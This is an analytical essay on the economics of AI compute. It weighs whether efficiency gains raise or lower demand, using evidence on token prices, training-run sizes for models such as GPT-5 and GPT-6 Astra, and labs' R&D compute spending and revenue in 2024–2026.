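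The estimated price elasticity of demand depends on which price the analyst uses. Epoch AI's figures suggest that token use has grown about tenfold a year. Combined with a 13-fold annual fall in the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score, that growth implies an elasticity of 0.9. But Zhang and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token on OpenRouter fell by only 17 per cent a year, which implies an elasticity of 12, though neither estimate isolates the effect of price on use.

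The average price fell so slowly because customers kept moving to better models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a token from a model of fixed quality fell by 71 per cent a year. On a logarithmic scale, buyers' moves to better or otherwise more expensive models offset about 85 per cent of that fall. Demirer and colleagues describe the same pattern in the 2026 journal version of their article, quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. In January 2025 the typical token came from a model that scored 0.30 on an index of benchmark results, and by the end of the year it came from one that scored 0.44.

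This upgrading can absorb an efficiency gain even if customers do no more tasks. A customer who moves to a model that needs three times the compute per task cancels out a threefold gain. But prices can't show whether customers are doing this, because a seller may charge the same for a better model that takes less compute to run.

### When cheaper models lead to more complex agents

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), an early version of the OpenRouter study, gives a reason to expect high elasticity. In its model, companies buy tokens from a few large labs and build agents with them. Each company chooses how many steps its agent reasons through, how much it keeps in memory and how many outside tools it uses. A more complex agent does better work but uses more tokens, so companies have reason to build more complex agents when the token price falls.

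For example, suppose a firm uses an agent to review contracts, and each mistake costs the firm $5. A simple agent uses 10,000 tokens per contract and gets 80 per cent right. A more complex one uses 100,000 tokens and gets 90 per cent right, which saves the firm an average of 50 cents a contract in mistakes. At $10 per million tokens, the complex agent costs 90 cents more per contract, so the firm chooses the simple one. If the price falls to $5, the complex agent costs only 45 cents more, and the firm switches. Its token use rises tenfold, and its bill rises from 10 cents a contract to 50 cents, even though the price per token has halved.

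This kind of demand grows in jumps. If the price halves again, the firm's bill drops to 25 cents, but the firm has no reason to use more tokens until another design becomes worth paying for. A study of small price changes would probably either miss the jump or include it and overstate the effect of the next price cut.

Zhang and Zhang simulated an industry of four labs and fifty companies that build agents. When they halved the token price, reasoning depth increased by 45 per cent, memory by 38 per cent and tool use by 25 per cent. The elasticity of demand for tokens was 1.42. If that elasticity held throughout the price cut, customers would use 2.7 times as many tokens and spend about a third more on them.

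The 1.42 comes from a simulation, not from customers' behaviour, although Zhang and Zhang describe the result as empirical confirmation of a Jevons paradox. They chose the parameters themselves, including the assumption that an advanced agent uses ten times the compute of a simple one. The simulation shows that an elasticity above one is possible under reasonable-looking assumptions, but it is much weaker evidence that the real figure is above one. The rise of long agentic jobs since late 2025 fits their account, but those jobs also became possible because models got better, so falling prices can't fully explain the rise.

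The claim that agents can absorb "effectively infinite amounts of compute" as long as the extra work pays for itself goes too far, because on any one task the extra work eventually costs more than it saves. Once the contract firm has the better agent, the agent's remaining mistakes cost the firm 50 cents a contract, so it will never pay more than another 50 cents a contract to remove them. To keep absorbing large efficiency gains, firms need new tasks as well as more thorough ways of doing the old ones.

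### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Most products also need work that cheaper tokens don't make cheaper. Suppose a software feature costs $100 to produce, of which $10 pays for AI and $90 for the people who decide what to build, check the code and sell the result. If AI becomes ten times more efficient and its price falls to match, the feature still costs $91. Even if demand for features has an elasticity of 2, the company sells only 21 per cent more of them and uses 88 per cent less compute. This example assumes that AI can't take over any of the people's work, so σ is zero.

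There is evidence of such a bottleneck in programming, the largest use of models on OpenRouter. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Much of the extra code may have been held up in testing and review, or not have been worth releasing.

At first, that result is less bad for data centres than it looks, because AI use takes up computing capacity whether or not anyone releases the resulting code. The risk comes later, when managers compare the AI bill with what the company has shipped. If they decide that half the activity was useless, they can cut it without losing any output.

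Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue more broadly that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the capability of the models. Demirer and colleagues make a similar point in their journal article. According to a passage that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, the applications that turn models into usable products are still at an early stage outside a few industries, and AI's economic effect will depend heavily on how fast companies build them and adapt their processes.

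Slow organisations may delay demand without capping it, because companies can hire more reviewers, redesign their approval process or let AI do some of the checking. Each change raises σ. This argument is plausible for code review but less convincing where the limit is customers' time, because people can only use so many apps, however quickly companies produce them.

Slow adoption can also leave chips idle for years. Suppose the number of tasks companies give AI doubles every year, with no limit in sight, while the compute per task falls by two-thirds. Total compute then shrinks by a third a year, as it might if demand had a ceiling. It grows again only when companies add tasks faster than better methods cut the compute per task, and by then many of the idle chips will be out of date.

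## What happened to training runs after efficiency gains

Suppose a lab used 100 units of compute to train its last model, and its methods then become three times as efficient. If nothing else changes, the optimisation model gives these sizes for the next run.

| Case | Compute for the next run |
|---|---|
| Fixed target that the last model already met | 0, or 33 to replace that model with an equal one |
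| γ = 2 | 58 |
| γ = 1 | 100 |
| γ = 0.5 | 300 |

A larger run doesn't by itself refute the fixed-target view, because labs that haven't reached the target still have a reason to train bigger models. Someone who thought in 2023 that GPT-4 was good enough for nearly all paying work should have expected frontier runs to shrink or stop soon afterwards, while someone who set the target at human-level ability had no reason to expect that yet. Past runs can therefore show that a particular target was too low, but not that there is no target.

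### Fivefold growth since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the top five language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. Labs ran more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. The cost of a run rose about 3.5-fold a year. Chips have recently delivered about 49 per cent more compute per dollar each year, so spending 3.5 times as much buys about 5.2 times the compute, which is close to the fivefold growth.

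Most of the growth therefore came from bigger budgets. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods also improved about threefold a year. At that rate, a lab could have increased its effective compute fivefold a year by raising physical compute only 1.7-fold. The labs with the largest runs instead raised physical compute fivefold a year, so their effective compute grew about 15-fold a year.

Outsiders estimate the size of a run in two main ways. If the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, they can use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Otherwise they start from the hardware:

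FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. The chip-hours Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 both imply a utilisation of about 35 per cent, measured against the chips' peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. This makes 35 per cent a sensible guess for other runs.

Outside estimates of training compute matter more now because the leading labs disclose less. OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020, but not that of GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 95 days at 35 per cent utilisation comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For later OpenAI models, outsiders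 have had to estimate compute from a rough cost or a rounded number of chips.

What counts as a model's training compute is also becoming less clear. A lab can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

The fivefold trend describes the largest models, which weren't always the best. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by 56 over that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but it didn't clearly beat the best models from competing labs.

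If methods improved threefold a year, then after two and a half years a model trained with three times GPT-4's physical compute had about 47 times its effective compute. Better methods supplied about 70 per cent of that increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the best models improved mainly through efficiency over that period. Labs could have used those gains to train models equal to GPT-4 with a fifteenth of the compute. Smaller developers did roughly this, but the leading labs kept their training runs at least as large as before.

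### The runs after DeepSeek-V3

The next very large training runs to appear after the sell-off of January 2025 were xAI's. Outside estimates put Grok 3, released in February 2025, at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4, released in July, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶, each more than 100 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3. These estimates are imprecise. Transformer reports that some people credit xAI with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a claim it calls dubious, while other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

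Grok 3 doesn't show how labs responded to DeepSeek, because it came out only three weeks after the sell-off and xAI must have planned the run, and done most of it, before then. Grok 4 is slightly better evidence, because by then xAI could have used DeepSeek's published methods to make the run smaller.

Grok 4 shows that a lab can use compute to make up for weaker methods. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". Its rivals reached about the same effective compute with higher algorithmic efficiency and less compute. If a lab in xAI's position learned its rivals' methods, it could match them with a smaller run, even while the leaders'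 runs kept growing.

DeepSeek put more compute into its later models. Post-training had taken about 0.2 per cent of V3's chip-hours. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget for V3.2 equal to more than 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training. The company acknowledged that V3.2 still had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and said it planned to scale up pre-training.

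DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed in April 2026. It uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. That took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times V3's total. DeepSeek had also redesigned the model to need much less compute on long texts, so the company whose efficiency had alarmed investors became even more efficient and trained a larger model. Its training compute grew about 2.2-fold a year between the two models, well below the fivefold trend, but American export controls restricted the chips it could buy, so nobody can tell how large a run it would have chosen without them.

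### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

After an efficiency gain, OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before.

Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale up post-training so that tripling its compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

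Post-training was such a small part of the total that tripling it cost very little. Suppose a lab spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, the figures Epoch AI uses to illustrate GPT-4.5. Tripling post-training would add $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a lab cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance, which would reduce the cost of the run from $202 million to about $22 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

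With the tenfold saving, OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 using a smaller run. Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 could have produced something better still, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time. The new methods needed many experiments, which take longer and use more compute on larger models, and high-quality training tasks, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

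OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000, and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half of its chips for three months. By one estimate, it was already using 44 per cent of its compute for inference, so the run would have left almost nothing for experiments.

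The optimisation model predicts a fall in training compute after a tenfold efficiency gain when γ is above 1. But the model assumes that a lab can scale up a new method as soon as it finds it, and OpenAI couldn't. The fixed-target view fits GPT-5 less well, because OpenAI used part of the gain to make a better model. OpenAI probably also used more compute on development overall, since its spending on experiments was rising.

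Labs couldn't keep making these gains with so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months. Tripling it again would then double the compute used in the whole run. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made much the same argument in a post quoted by Transformer, writing that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

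In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. This was a useful test, because if reasoning training had permanently reduced the compute that frontier models need, GPT-6 should have used less than GPT-4.5.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it the company's largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said at a briefing that the company used the chips for pre-training, the stage it had cut back for GPT-5 (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, Yicai, 2026).

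If "largest" refers to compute, that statement alone confirms the forecast. It could also refer to the number of chips, though, and OpenAI hasn't published a FLOP total. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. A rough estimate has to rest on four assumptions:

- **Chips:** 100,000 of them run throughout. OpenAI said "more than", but some would have been out of service at any time.
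- **Speed:** each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 8-bit. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell, and these are approximate peak speeds for that generation.
- **Utilisation:** 35 per cent, as in the Meta and DeepSeek runs.
- **Duration:** 60 to 120 days, a range around the 90 to 100 days reported for GPT-4.

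| Duration | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 120 days | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and still reached only about 35 per cent of the peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The weakest assumption is the length of the training run. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists April 2026 as the end date of the model's training data, about five months before release. Post-training and safety tests had to fit into that time, but pre-training could have begun well before April, because labs can add recent text late in a run.

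Brockman's figure of just over 100,000 GPUs is much more believable than the 100,000 server racks that PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took Huang to mean. A rack of that type holds 72 GPUs, so the run would have needed 7.2 million of them, with nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

GPT-4.5's training compute has to be estimated from its cost. Epoch AI used $200 million as an illustrative figure but expected the true cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million spent on training Grok 4. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 35 per cent utilisation, $200 million buys 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million buys 3.1 × 10²⁶. Astra's pre-training would have passed the higher figure after about 41 days in 16-bit arithmetic. Given the ranges for both models, Astra used between 1.5 and 15 times as much compute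 as GPT-4.5, with three or four times a reasonable central guess, so the forecast was almost certainly right.

Astra still fell well short of the long trend. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have brought OpenAI's largest run to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The estimates above imply that its largest runs grew between 2.4- and 3.5-fold a year. Reinforcement learning would add to Astra's total, but even doubling the compute would leave the run below the trend. You had told Transformer that fivefold growth in a company's computing capacity was itself ambitious, and that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra may have reached that size sooner, depending on how long its run lasted and how much of the arithmetic OpenAI did in 8 bits.

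No comparable chip count seems to be public for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 4, so Astra is a single data point. In its case, a tenfold saving in pre-training made OpenAI's flagship run smaller for only one generation. The next step may be larger, since PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, though that figure comes from the GPUs' seller.

Brockman's comments on the uses of extra capability give both views some support. The president of OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot, told Stratechery that it's "not clear" people benefit from more intelligent models in ordinary chat, especially if they use it in place of a search engine. That is very close to the good-enough argument. But OpenAI built Astra mainly for agents that operate a computer and do professional work, where it expected customers to notice the difference. Brockman also described the company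 as so "compute bottlenecked" that it had to choose among its projects, and it had cancelled its video product, Sora. A lab that short of compute can use whatever a more efficient method frees.

### Faster progress without faster-growing runs

Capabilities can also improve faster while training runs keep growing at the same rate. This seems to have happened at Anthropic in the year to October 2026.

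METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI itself.

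Working from public data, Benjamin Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a jump on agentic tasks might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that labs couldn't sustain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave METR internal data on training compute in each area of its work, which put METR in a better position than any outsider to rule this out.

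Readers can't check the finding, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4-fold when METR included models from other labs.

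If the pace of capability gains doubled but growth in training compute did not, methods must have improved at much more than twice their old rate. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the new rate at 2.5 to 3 times the old one. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, and methods improve tenfold, or 1 order. Together they raise effective compute by 1.7 orders a year. To double that to 3.4 while training compute still adds 0.7, methods have to add 2.7 orders a year, which is 2.7 times their old rate.

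In this example, Anthropic could have kept its old pace of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year while cutting its training compute tenfold. Instead, it progressed faster. If the finding is right, it is the most direct evidence so far that a leading lab uses a large efficiency gain to improve capability. However, the fivefold and tenfold rates are estimates for the industry, and Anthropic's own rates are secret. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute could well have kept growing at the old rate.

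The gain may have come from reasoning training again. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each lab sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same change a year later, and AI assistance may have contributed less than METR supposes. In that case Anthropic should run out of gains that take little compute, as OpenAI did, and then need larger runs to keep up its pace.

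Public benchmarks can't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that in the months when reasoning models appeared, labs also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, so it is hard to tell which change sped up progress.

An earlier essay, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, described the gains of 2024 and 2025 as essentially free. It used METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. Historically, both task length and compute use had grown three- to fourfold a year. Then task length grew much faster while compute costs kept growing at their old rate, which gave labs about two years' worth of normal progress at no extra cost. The essay's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's progress showed no sign of slowing through at least October 2026.

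The gains also took more compute if experiments are included. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and that this growth in R&D compute accounts for a large part of the speed-up. Tadepalli and METR could both be right about compute, because the compute a lab uses for experiments can grow much faster than the compute it uses for the runs that produce its models.

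### What the size of a run can prove

Training compute and efficiency have risen together since 2020, and so has the money available to AI companies. It is tempting to conclude that efficiency gains increased the demand for training compute. The optimisation model shows how little the trend proves. Multiplying the best C by the price p gives the lab's spending on a run:

spending = k^(1/γ) × (e/p)^((1−γ)/γ)

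Spending on the largest runs rose about 3.5-fold a year. If methods improved threefold a year and chips became 1.49 times cheaper per operation, then e/p, the effective computing power per dollar, rose about 4.5-fold a year. Any value of γ fits these figures if k, the general level of demand for better models, grew at the right rate.

| γ | Annual growth in k that fits the record |
|---|---|
| 0.54 | none |
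| 1 | 3.5-fold |
| 2 | 55-fold |

In the first row, efficiency gains and cheaper chips caused all the growth in spending. In the second, they caused none of it, and in the third, they held spending down while demand rose steeply. A 55-fold rise in demand every year since 2020 is hard to believe, so the record is evidence against a γ as high as 2. But it doesn't distinguish between the first two rows, which imply different answers to whether the next efficiency gain will make runs more expensive.

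Even that conclusion assumes that labs could choose their budgets. If they were short of money, the 3.5-fold trend mostly reflects investors' growing willingness to fund them and is weak evidence of the value of the last unit of compute.

Causation may also run from compute to efficiency. Large budgets pay for the experiments that find better methods, and some methods only prove useful at large scale. Rising investment would then produce both bigger runs and faster efficiency gains, even if neither the efficiency gains nor demand for efficiency made the runs bigger.

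Better methods can also delay a run without changing how much compute labs want in the long term. If methods improve threefold a year, a lab that waits four months needs about 31 per cent less compute for the same model. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, said a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run. During the wait, an outsider would see a small run and might wrongly conclude that the lab isn't interested in larger ones.

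Shortages of data have a similar effect. Epoch AI lists high-quality text for pre-training and well-built tasks for reinforcement learning as possible limits. A lab that runs out of either gets less from each extra unit of compute, so its training runs may stop growing even though customers would still pay for a better model. It would look as if customers were satisfied with existing capabilities, although the cause was a shortage of data.

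The clearest evidence for the fixed-target view would be a lab that chose a smaller frontier training run after an efficiency gain, despite having spare money, chips and data, and didn't later return to larger runs. GPT-5 is the closest case on record, but OpenAI was short of chips and time.

The effect on construction will take longer to appear. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Builders who started in the weeks after DeepSeek's breakthrough would finish in early 2027, so the training runs of 2025 and 2026 relied largely on sites chosen before it. OpenAI still chose in 2026 to use 100,000 chips for one model when it had other work for them, but it had decided earlier how many chips it would own.

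## What labs spend on compute in total, and what capability earns them

The final training run for a released model uses only a small part of a leading lab's compute. A lab can shrink that run, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and still spend far more than before on developing better models.

### OpenAI's bill for 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents that the company showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes research from training, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

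Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between early 2024 and early 2025. The largest run was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI multiplied the number of H100 chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price of a chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million. All the final runs together, including those for GPT-4o and the first reasoning models, cost roughly a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, training data written by models, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

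The investor documents included projections for the last months of 2024, so the totals are approximate. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D compute was $6 billion and the final runs took about 8 per cent of it. Even at the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5's run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D compute.

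If a new method had made those final runs ten times cheaper and changed nothing else, OpenAI would have saved about $430 million, or 6 per cent of its compute bill. To reduce its demand for compute by much more than that, it would also have had to spend less on experiments or inference.

OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, up from $5 billion. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on all compute that year, and its leaked accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In 2024, inference cost OpenAI about 49 cents for each dollar of revenue. At the same ratio, inference would have cost $6.4 billion in 2025, leaving $9.6 billion for R&D. OpenAI therefore appears to have nearly doubled its spending on R&D compute while cutting the compute used in the final training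 run of its flagship model, GPT-5.

### Two smaller labs

Labs rarely disclose their spending, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the estimated cost of each company's released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
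|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

They priced each run by the chip-hours it needed. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because labs pay for a model before releasing it.

MiniMax's figure is the least certain because much of it comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the experiments for those models.

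The shares are also of spending, not operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs and waits between tests. If final runs take 10 per cent of the spending and run chips at 35 per cent of their peak speed, while experiments take the rest and run them at 20 per cent, final runs account for about 16 per cent of the operations.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

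### Spending in 2026

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million for the whole of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it came to almost $10 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Greg Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 total.

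These totals include inference, which can grow simply because more people use existing models. Anthropic's figures allow a rough split between R&D and inference. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The prospectus Anthropic filed before its planned share sale shows compute and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which leaves about $6.5 billion for everything else.

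| Anthropic | Average half-year in 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $2.05 billion | about $6.5 billion | 3.2-fold |
| Serving customers | $1.35 billion | $2.4 billion | 1.8-fold |
| Revenue | $2.25 billion | $16.3 billion | 7.2-fold |

The $6.5 billion may include some other uses, but *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also reports that less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers. Kahn's $9.7 billion figure for R&D computing is larger than the entire compute bill, so it probably includes researchers' pay.

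Anthropic spent 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and 15 cents in early 2026. Some of that fall must have come from more efficient serving and some from selling more expensive models, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the proportions. It more than tripled its spending on R&D compute rather than keeping the difference as profit. That fits Amodei's prediction about what labs would do with their savings, though only for the company he runs.

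R&D took about 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and about the same share of OpenAI's in 2024. If better models were no longer profitable and a lab stopped developing them, it would immediately need nearly three quarters less compute. That is a much larger drop than the 40 per cent in the earlier example of a lab that reaches a fixed target.

Anthropic's third-quarter spending overstates how much computing it did. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of that spending bought short-term capacity, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than its long-term contracts. But Anthropic would have had no reason to pay that premium if it had had compute to spare.

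### The labs' share of the world's chips

The leading labs' choices matter less to total demand than their fame suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Anthropic probably had more than a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three used between a fifth and a third of the world's working AI compute, depending on how quickly new chips go into service and whether the count includes compute that cloud companies use to run the labs' models for their own customers.

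Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of that went to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's models for business customers. The rest went to its AI lab, DeepMind, and Google's other services. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute and used only part of it for frontier AI. The remaining chips run smaller labs' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and software for biology and robotics.

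Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic use 20 of the world's 100 units of compute, and quadruple their use in a year while world capacity grows 2.6-fold. They will then use 80 units out of 260. Even if they put every efficiency gain into capability, some chips will sit idle unless everyone else more than doubles their use, from 80 units to 180.

That could change within a few years. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies keep growing a third faster than the industry and use about 80 per cent of the world's compute within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Demand for compute would then depend heavily on whether those two companies still found better models worth their cost.

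### Revenue in 2026

Customers have been paying those two companies much more. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, added up the companies' annualized revenue. The total tripled in 2024, rose more than fourfold in 2025, and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Hardly any company with more than $1 billion in revenue has ever grown even 100 per cent a year.

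Some of that growth would have come without better models. You and Bye distinguish progress (new capabilities that people will pay for) from diffusion (more people adopting existing capabilities). They expect that revenue would keep rising for a while as adoption spread, even if models stopped improving tomorrow. They trace the acceleration in 2026 to coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT had produced a similar burst in 2023, and OpenAI's growth slowed the year after. If AI revenue grows in bursts like these, continued growth depends on how many more times models become good enough for much wider use.

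Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) considers whether this reflects a pause in exponential growth or demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products approaching saturation.

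A third possible explanation for the slowdown is that Anthropic's models had a poor run compared with rivals'. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the slowdown followed several Opus versions that users disliked and the impressive debut of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50 per cent to $10 billion in the same quarter, which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes to demand for its newer models and business products. This would be stronger evidence that customers pay for capability if OpenAI had not also been cutting prices aggressively, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes. Lower prices alone could have brought in some of the customers.

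OpenAI's revenue jumped after its largest training run, then stayed flat for two months. It was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the quarter was going nearly 20 per cent worse than OpenAI had projected. Two months is too short a period to show saturation. Price cuts can also keep revenue flat even as use grows, but OpenAI presumably allowed for its own prices in the projection.

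### The price of the best model

Top models have been getting more expensive, even as any given level of capability gets cheaper. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* that Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. OpenAI, however, cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent to $1.20. An output token from Fable 5 therefore cost about 42 times as much as one from Luna.

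Tunguz, an investor, also compared prices with scores on a general index of model ability. In August 2026, mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 96 per cent as high as the most expensive ones, at about 40 per cent of the cost. The cheapest models scored 84 per cent as high, at 1 to 5 per cent of the cost.

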